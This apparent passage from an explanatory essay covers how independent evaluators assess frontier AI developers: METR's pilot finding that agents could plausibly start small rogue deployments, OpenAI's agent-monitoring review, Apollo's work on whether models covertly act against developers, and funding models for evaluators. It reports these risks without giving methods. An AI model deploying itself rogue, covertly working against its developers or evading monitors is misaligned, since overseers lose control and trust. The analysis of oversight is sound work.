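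METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. In its *Progress Report* (2026), addressed to its supporters, METR says the breadth and depth of the work let it bound the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. The pilot assessed companies rather than individual models, so it could also cover systems the public may never use, and METR can repeat it without waiting for a model release.

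The companies had no right to approve the public report. Under some earlier agreements, METR needed a company's approval to publish an evaluation. This time it sent the companies the draft as notice, and after they commented, it made minor corrections and added some information.

METR also says that it agreed to let any company leave silently at any point before approving the release of its information, so a company could presumably read its private report before deciding whether to stay. Suppose that five developers start and one leaves after an alarming private report. If METR can announce the departure, readers will suspect that the report was very bad, so a developer with a moderately bad report may do better to stay. If the departure is secret, readers see four participants and don't know that a fifth left. Readers therefore can't learn much from the pilot's public report about developers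 that don't appear in it, because a missing company may have left, declined to join or never been invited.

METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgment. A number of interesting details that supported its main claims were redacted without notice.

METR says its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced its decision to offer the silent exit and its relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

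Avoiding comparisons is a larger loss than leaving out a weak claim, which is ordinary caution. An evaluator with inside access to four competitors is one of the few parties that can say which has the weakest controls. If it publishes only an industry-wide verdict, that company faces no more pressure than the others. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that the overall verdict was wrong. But METR says future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

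The terms didn't improve steadily after that. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test how the company monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a full 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. Reuters reports that in the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood could say that OpenAI had redacted non-public information. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

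### What the evaluators asked for

On September 18, soon after the heads of several developers had called for evaluators to work inside their companies, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, published an open letter with its own conditions. More than 100 people signed it at first, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all in a personal capacity. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026) sets five conditions: independence, several evaluators with different expertise, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees.

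The signatories also want developers and evaluators to standardise, codify and enforce such conditions. They give AEF-1, the Forum's standard set of terms, as an example and cite METR's pilot as an early adoption of it. METR didn't always flag redactions in that pilot, so early adoption evidently didn't secure everything the letter asks for.

Negotiations with the developers were already difficult. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' sources said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, and that Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by October 8. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full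 text of reports.

### Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's agreements

Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators* on October 15, 2026. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

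OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16, each for a different task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe them:

- **Apollo Research** will send six people for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
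- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training (a field called interpretability) to help OpenAI find and correct faults.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, has preliminary agreement.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended.

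| Term | Forum's letter | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Capabilities, risks, serious incidents and company practices | METR: risks, incidents and practices. Lowest tier: narrow questions | A separate task for each assessor. METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
| Internal material | What senior staff doing similar work can see, except sensitive data about customers and other third parties | METR: roughly what risk-assessment staff can see, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Other tiers: less | Apollo: code, data and model versions for agreed claims, models and periods. Transluce: models and documents that OpenAI has approved. Goodfire: "deep access", undefined |
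| Talking to staff | Candid one-to-one conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR as colleagues | Apollo: staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest others. Transluce: researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Right to publish | Evaluator has full editorial control | Top and middle tiers: no approval needed. Lowest tier: approval needed | Apollo: two reports with its own conclusions. Goodfire: some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
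| Redactions | Through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests such as privacy and security | Top and middle tiers: evaluators can dispute them publicly. METR: narrow categories only | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain the effect |
| Developer's withdrawal | No condition | None reported | None reported |
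| Retaliation | Protection from lawsuits and loss of funding | None reported | None reported |

On paper, METR has much better terms at Anthropic than any of the four assessors has at OpenAI. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the risks of misaligned AI.

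Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier have much weaker rights. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a relationship. New evaluators may well make mistakes that Anthropic can spot, and a right to comment would be enough to correct them. The right to approve also lets Anthropic block an accurate report.

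Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators posting examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect (Clubic, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). The biggest difference is probably that a bank doesn't choose its examiners. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially, although it pays Accenture to evaluate it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

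OpenAI's agreement with Apollo has an unusual clause restricting what Apollo can publish from conversations. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a safety check didn't run for a week. Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The clause has a reasonable purpose, since offhand remarks can be wrong. But Apollo may never hear such a remark. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could deter an employee worried about keeping their job almost as much as a ban would.

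### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the November agreements give the four evaluators very narrow access. Only two seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed.

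Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had written that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.

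Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks OpenAI deserves credit for choosing four credible partners when nobody forced it to, but that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment. He is least impressed by the agreement with Goodfire, which looks to him like contract work. Its main audience is indeed OpenAI's own researchers, so it could make training safer without telling the public much about OpenAI.

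OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. It also says that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely for being unflattering. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access.

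The lack of standards explains why the agreements differ from one another, but not why they are so much narrower than what Altman had promised. Anthropic had no standards to follow either, and a month earlier it had agreed to let METR see roughly what its own risk-assessment staff see. So the critics seem to be right about the gap. Whether the gap matters depends on what the assessors can find with their current access and whether OpenAI expands that access in later phases.

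### The case for secrecy

Developers have real secrets to protect. An evaluator who has seen how one company trains its models could take that knowledge to a competitor, deliberately or not, and most good evaluators work with several developers. Publishing some details would also help attackers. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators access to information it can't publish, and relies on them to share evidence and their reasoned conclusions.

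Another argument for secrecy is that publication could make AI development less safe. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show others how to go faster, worsening the risks METR worries about.

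METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on that evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This was a clear improvement on the spring pilot, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the public still has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. METR estimated the acceleration at between 1.3 and 3 times, and much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. McCandlish says this project is separate from the embedded evaluators, so it doesn't show how the October terms work.

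Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues the opposite in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that the science of these risks is too immature for evaluators to simply certify that a company is safe, and that they should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists, who gain less from faster progress than company employees, could then form their own views, and readers could tell which evaluators are rigorous and which are too friendly. Cotra admits that perfect transparency is impossible, and that METR and Redwood published neither their prompts nor their code with the Hugging Face report.

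Cotra also wants competitors to read the evidence, because developers mostly learn about each other's safety practices from public documents. Anthropic fears that competitors will learn from what it publishes. These positions only partly conflict, because evidence about how well a safeguard works mainly helps other developers build better safeguards, unlike evidence about what makes research faster, which mainly speeds up their work. The hard cases are facts that do both, such as how a company trains a model to follow instructions. At present, the company that holds the sensitive information decides what to remove from a report, and the evaluator can only object. An independent reader, perhaps at a government institute, could read the full report and say whether the removed passages support its conclusions.

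### Protecting both sides' secrets

Evaluators have secrets too, because a developer that runs a test on its own computers sees the questions. If the evaluator runs it instead, the developer has to hand over the model's weights, which are among its most valuable property. One technical proposal would protect both sides by running the test in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer chip that keeps its contents encrypted even from the computer's owner:

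1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test, and both inspect it.
2. The chip produces a signed statement showing that it is running that program and no other.
3. The developer sends in its encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in its encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the result they have agreed on, such as a total score.

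Testing inside an enclave works best for a fixed set of questions with answers that a computer can mark. If the developer can repeat the test as often as it likes and see the result for every question, it will learn something about the questions, so the program has to limit both the number of runs and the detail of the results. Researchers have also broken some enclaves by tampering with the hardware, which is a problem if the developer owns the building where the hardware is kept. An enclave is little help to an evaluator who needs to follow up a strange answer, read a month of logs or talk to an engineer.

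A simpler technique could reveal later changes to a redacted report. The evaluator runs the full text through a hash function, which produces a short code, and publishes the code with the redacted version. The code reveals practically nothing about the hidden passages, especially if the evaluator adds random characters to the text first. If a court or regulator later obtains the full text, it can run the same calculation to confirm that nobody has altered it. The check doesn't show whether the redactions were justified.

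When evaluators work inside a company, developers mostly rely on supervision. OpenAI accompanied the METR and Redwood researchers on site during the summer exercise and gave them devices that never left the premises. At Anthropic, METR's embedded team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Reuters reports that developers have also discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

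These measures protect secrets but weaken the evaluation somewhat. Employees are likely to be less candid when a colleague is watching. A ban on working for two developers at once would make comparisons harder and require more experts, who are already scarce. Company devices and a separate team seem better, because they make leaks harder without affecting whom the evaluators can question.

### When employees talk to evaluators

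Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him orally he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual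 property. Wang said OpenAI had instead objected to her accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI says that all three fired researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described, and denied that the company dismisses anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which urged it to keep working with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

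OpenAI hasn't published the findings of its investigation, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report whose sources said the dismissals were for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. By that account and Korbak's and Balesni's own, contact with evaluators was at least part of the reason, but the parties dispute whether it broke the rules. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, although it is narrower than METR had wanted.

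Either way, the employees who remain may conclude that talking to an evaluator is dangerous. Wang wrote that the message to them was clear. A developer could reduce this fear by writing down in advance what staff may tell evaluators, promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it, and giving written reasons if it thinks someone hasn't. In its letter, the Forum asks for candid conversations with staff, but the clause on retaliation covers only the evaluators. In its own proposal of October 14, METR asks developers to allow private interviews, which would help employees who don't want their managers to know what they said. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can speak to, so the source would usually be fairly easy to guess.

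A developer can retaliate against an evaluator much more quietly, by not inviting it back. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood said they worried about deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. The Forum's signatories want funding that continues even after an unflattering report, and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. A contract can rule out a lawsuit, but it can hardly make a developer invite a critic back, so an evaluator also needs enough income to survive without the next invitation.

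## Paying for monitoring

An evaluator that can manage without a developer's next invitation must get its money somewhere else, and every possible payer has interests of its own. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted that the autumn's pledges to embed outside evaluators left open who would fund them. There are six main candidates:

| Who pays | Effect on the monitor's incentives | Main weakness |
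|---|---|---|
| The audited developer | A mild report helps the monitor keep its client | Leniency |
| A pool that developers pay into | No single developer can withdraw the monitor's fee | Developers may stay out of the pool or take control of it |
| Philanthropic donors | The monitor has to satisfy donors instead of developers | Donors can stop giving, and may have ties to developers or firm views about AI |
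| Taxpayers | Findings about one company don't affect the monitor's income | Politicians can cut the budget or protect a favoured company |
| Users of the results | The monitor earns more if its results are useful | Published results are hard to sell, and clients may prefer certain answers |
| Insurers | A missed danger costs the insurer money | The insurer pays only up to the limit of the policy |

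### When the developer pays

Suppose an evaluator has five clients that each pay it $4 million a year. If one client leaves over a harsh report, the evaluator loses 20% of its $20 million income. This risk exists even if the client never threatens to leave. If the chance of losing the client at the next renewal is 10% after a mild report and 60% after a harsh one, the harsh report costs the evaluator 0.5 × $4 million = $2 million a year on average, and more if other clients read the report and look for a gentler evaluator. If the same $20 million came from a pool, and a lottery decided which developers the evaluator examined, a harsh report would put none of that income at risk.

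The standard warning comes from financial auditing. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the auditor Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and ignored signs of fraud there. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN says people will always suspect partiality in a "pay-for-play business", and that accreditors should therefore supervise the auditors. But the Enron scandal alone doesn't show how much payment usually distorts an auditor's judgment.

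Credit ratings offer better evidence because one agency changed who paid. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

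S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this rise cut the interest on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, worth $51,000 a year to the issuer in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, or the issuer had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in the bond market wouldn't explain this pattern, since it would have affected Moody's ratings too.

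Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, though. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974, when it had less money for research and perhaps less information from issuers. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults, and quicker to do so, once issuers paid them. It interprets the same rise in ratings as a sign of better information. Both accounts could be partly right, since an agency can do more research and still favour its best customers. The ratings evidence is fairly convincing that who pays an assessor affects its conclusions, but it doesn't settle whether those conclusions become less accurate.

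Charging the people who read the results creates different problems. Once a safety report is public, nobody needs to buy it, so an evaluator funded by subscriptions has to keep its best findings private. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical analysis, concludes that agencies produce too little information when investors pay. Readers can also have a stake in the results. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that raters lean towards the positions of the investors who pay them, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. A fund would presumably want a clean report on an AI developer if it owned the developer's shares, and a damning one if it had bet against them.

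The same theoretical analysis suggests that regulators' reliance on ratings probably distorted the ratings more than the choice of payer did. The same could happen in AI evaluation if a law or a large customer made a passing report a condition of selling a model. A lenient report would then become much more valuable, and developers would look harder for someone willing to write one.

### The Gujarat experiment

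The best evidence on reforming auditors' pay comes from factory pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India. The state's High Court had introduced a scheme in 1996 that required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory in the study chose and paid a private firm, which measured its air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the factory and the regulator.

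The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, despite strict rules. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (then roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

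The researchers studied all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random and changed four things for them:

1. **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, which covered the average cost of the work and a small profit. The researchers had raised the money, so the factories didn't pay.
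3. **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

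The other factories stayed under the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of them, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

| Final round of audits, second year | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
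| Dust readings that back-checks put in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors seem to have preferred figures just below the limit because these let a factory pass without looking suspiciously clean. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far more dust readings just below the limit than the back-checks found.

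Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more violations in the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't simply be due to honest firms joining the experiment. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so accurately when they had a financial incentive.

Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the other group, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

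The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the pollution cuts. When inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% when pollution was below one and a half times the limit. More accurate audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where a penalty was likely.

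Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and back-checks together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. They added accuracy pay a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories. That suggests accuracy pay had an effect of its own, but they didn't randomly assign auditors to receive it, so another change that year could be responsible.

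Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money without doing better audits. If factories still choose their auditors, a lenient auditor will find work despite occasional checks. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. This seems right, and it is a reason to be wary of AI arrangements that copy only the pool.

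The researchers estimate that the reform's total cost was about $1,300 per factory and its benefits about $7,300, but they call both figures far from definitive. The experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that back-checkers could eventually start colluding with auditors.

AI evaluation would be harder to reform this way. An engineer can return to the same pipe ten days later and measure the same pollutant. A second evaluator can rerun a fixed set of questions but can't easily repeat three weeks of interviews and log-reading, and the developer may have updated the model in the meantime. Random assignment also works better with dozens of auditors. If only three evaluators are qualified to examine a developer, the developer still has a one-in-three chance of getting the one it would have chosen. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's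 business, as an evaluator of an AI company clearly does, but longer assignments also give the two sides more time to become friends.

### A pool on the TÜV model

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pool for AI modelled on Germany's technical inspection associations, known as TÜV. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. A trained inspector could have found the fault. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the first TÜV. Today TÜV organisations inspect cars and medical devices, among other things.

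In the proposal, the leading developers would each contribute to an AI Assessment Fund, perhaps paying 0.05% of what they spend on equipment and buildings for general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would be roughly $10–50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, rotate them after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the initial funding.

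The boiler owners had a stronger reason to pay than AI developers do. An explosion wrecked the owner's business, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on strangers. Koivula and Tlaie's fund would also have to go further than most inspection systems, because companies wouldn't choose their own inspectors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. If they were right, TÜV shows that an industry can build respected inspectors, but it isn't a precedent for taking that choice away from companies.

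Who controls the pool matters as much as who funds it. If five clients separately pay the evaluator in the earlier example equal shares of its $20 million income, an offended client can withdraw $4 million. If all the money comes from one pool, and the developers on its board can drop an evaluator they dislike, one harsh report could cost the evaluator the whole $20 million. A pool that developers control could therefore make evaluators more timid than separate contracts do. To prevent this, the pool's rules could let the board dismiss an evaluator only for work that back-checks show to be inaccurate.

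A guaranteed income can also make evaluators lazy. Suppose an evaluator saves $1 million by skimping on an audit, and the fund back-checks 20% of audits. If a back-check always exposes skimping, the evaluator will do the work properly only if getting caught costs it more than $1 million ÷ 0.2 = $5 million. If a back-check exposes skimping only half the time, getting caught must cost more than $10 million. Both amounts exceed the $4 million fee, so withholding payment for the audit isn't enough, and the evaluator must also risk losing future assignments. The fund could instead check more audits, but with so few qualified people, each back-check might mean one fewer original audit.

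### Dividing the bill

A fund also has to decide how much each developer pays. Suppose six developers of unequal size need to raise $60 million a year, and each member gets an audit that customers trust, worth 0.1% of its AI revenue. That value includes only what a developer loses by staying out. A general rise in trust is a public good that also benefits outsiders, so it gives nobody a reason to join. The last four columns are in millions of dollars.

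| Developer | AI revenue | Share of computing power | Worth of membership | Equal levy | Levy by revenue | Levy by computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | 20% | 40 | 10 | 24 | 12 |
| B | $25 billion | 25% | 25 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| C | $16 billion | 10% | 16 | 10 | 9.6 | 6 |
| D | $12 billion | 25% | 12 | 10 | 7.2 | 15 |
| E | $5 billion | 15% | 5 | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| F | $2 billion | 5% | 2 | 10 | 1.2 | 3 |
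| **Who gains by staying out** | | | | E and F | Nobody | D, E and F |

With an equal levy, E saves $10 million by staying out and loses an audit worth $5 million to it. F gains even more by staying out. If the fund still needs $60 million, because most of its costs are permanent staff and test development, the other four must pay $15 million each, which is too much for D. When D leaves, each remaining member's share rises to $20 million, so C leaves. The share then rises to $30 million, and B leaves. A would then have to pay the whole $60 million for something worth $40 million to it, so the fund collapses.

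A levy of 0.06% of revenue keeps every developer in the scheme, but only because the example assumes that the value of an audit is proportional to revenue. If A were so well known that customers trusted it without an audit, the audit might be worth only $20 million to it. A would then gain $4 million by leaving, and the rate for the others would rise to 0.1% of revenue, which is all that membership is worth to them. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, since a start-up that trains a very capable model before it has anything to sell would pay nothing. At a company like Google or Meta, accountants could spend months disputing how much advertising revenue comes from AI.

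A levy on computing power comes closer to charging for the risk, since the most capable models generally take a lot of computing to train. But in the example it drives out D, E and F, which use a lot of computing relative to their sales and together account for 45% of the total. Those may be the developers a monitor most wants to examine. Koivula and Tlaie's levy on capital spending would probably have a similar effect, because so much of that spending goes on data centres.

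A voluntary fund should therefore probably base its fees mainly on revenue, perhaps with a minimum payment for anyone training a very large model. If a law made payment compulsory, the fund could charge by computing power without losing members. Developers would then have a reason to under-report their computing use, so the fund would need to check that use too.

### How AI evaluators are funded now

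Philanthropy pays for much of today's independent evaluation. METR says that it relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. But in an earlier fundraising appeal, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

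Most of the donors METR names are private, including the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. METR also receives taxpayer money through support from the UK AI Security Institute and a contract to advise the European AI Office, though the contract provides a small part of its income.

METR's funding has grown quickly. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR's part in a joint project with the research organisation RAND. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of around $5 million in 2026. An August 2026 entry in METR's *Updates* reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. An evaluator with that much funding can do without a developer's goodwill for a while. But METR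 has to compete with AI companies for researchers, and Barnes's appeal described the companies' pay as skyrocketing.

METR still benefits from developers, who give it large amounts of free tokens (the units in which companies charge for using a model) and access to models that nobody outside can buy. According to NPR, METR has acknowledged that this gives it an incentive to keep relations cordial. An evaluator quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributed short testing periods and limited access to the same problem.

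SecureBio's experience shows how little a donor can do to get evaluators more testing time. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days to test an Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. The Forum's standard, AEF-1, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies have all the bargaining power and that only a legal requirement would change this. More money would let SecureBio hire more testers for those four days, but it wouldn't give them more time.

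Governments could pay for more of the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) points to federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that already work with American agencies on AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they depend on their government sponsor rather than on developers' money. But an agency that is eager to use a new model may not want to hear many reasons to wait. Tax funding is easiest to justify for finding dangers to outsiders, since developers have too little reason to pay for that work.

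### Shared donors and overlapping staff

Evaluators that refuse developers' money still face questions about their independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the people and money behind the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He argues that many of them grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on reducing risks from AI, and that people move freely between AI companies, the movement's charities and the evaluators. Page Hedley, for instance, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, a Forum member. A METR board member was previously a founding adviser at Transluce.

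Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) adds that METR's staff includes former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR has also disclosed that it works out of a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees.

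Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps to fund foundations that support METR. Protos didn't verify the claim. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, one of the grantmakers Bass named, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. METR's public donor list includes neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, the other foundation Bass named, but the list is incomplete.

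Evaluators and their defenders reply that people who know enough to do the work have probably met those they assess, as Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest. The test in its policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less.

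Bak-Coleman uses that test against METR, asking how readers would feel if oil companies' investors had funded the charities behind a group of pollution inspectors. His argument is about whether the public can be expected to trust these organisations, and on that point he is persuasive. He doesn't identify a finding that a donor changed, and this argument doesn't need one. But a map of connections is weak evidence of biased findings, and it doesn't even show which way the bias would run. A donor who fears AI might prefer alarming reports, while a foundation that holds Anthropic shares would have a financial reason to prefer reassuring ones.

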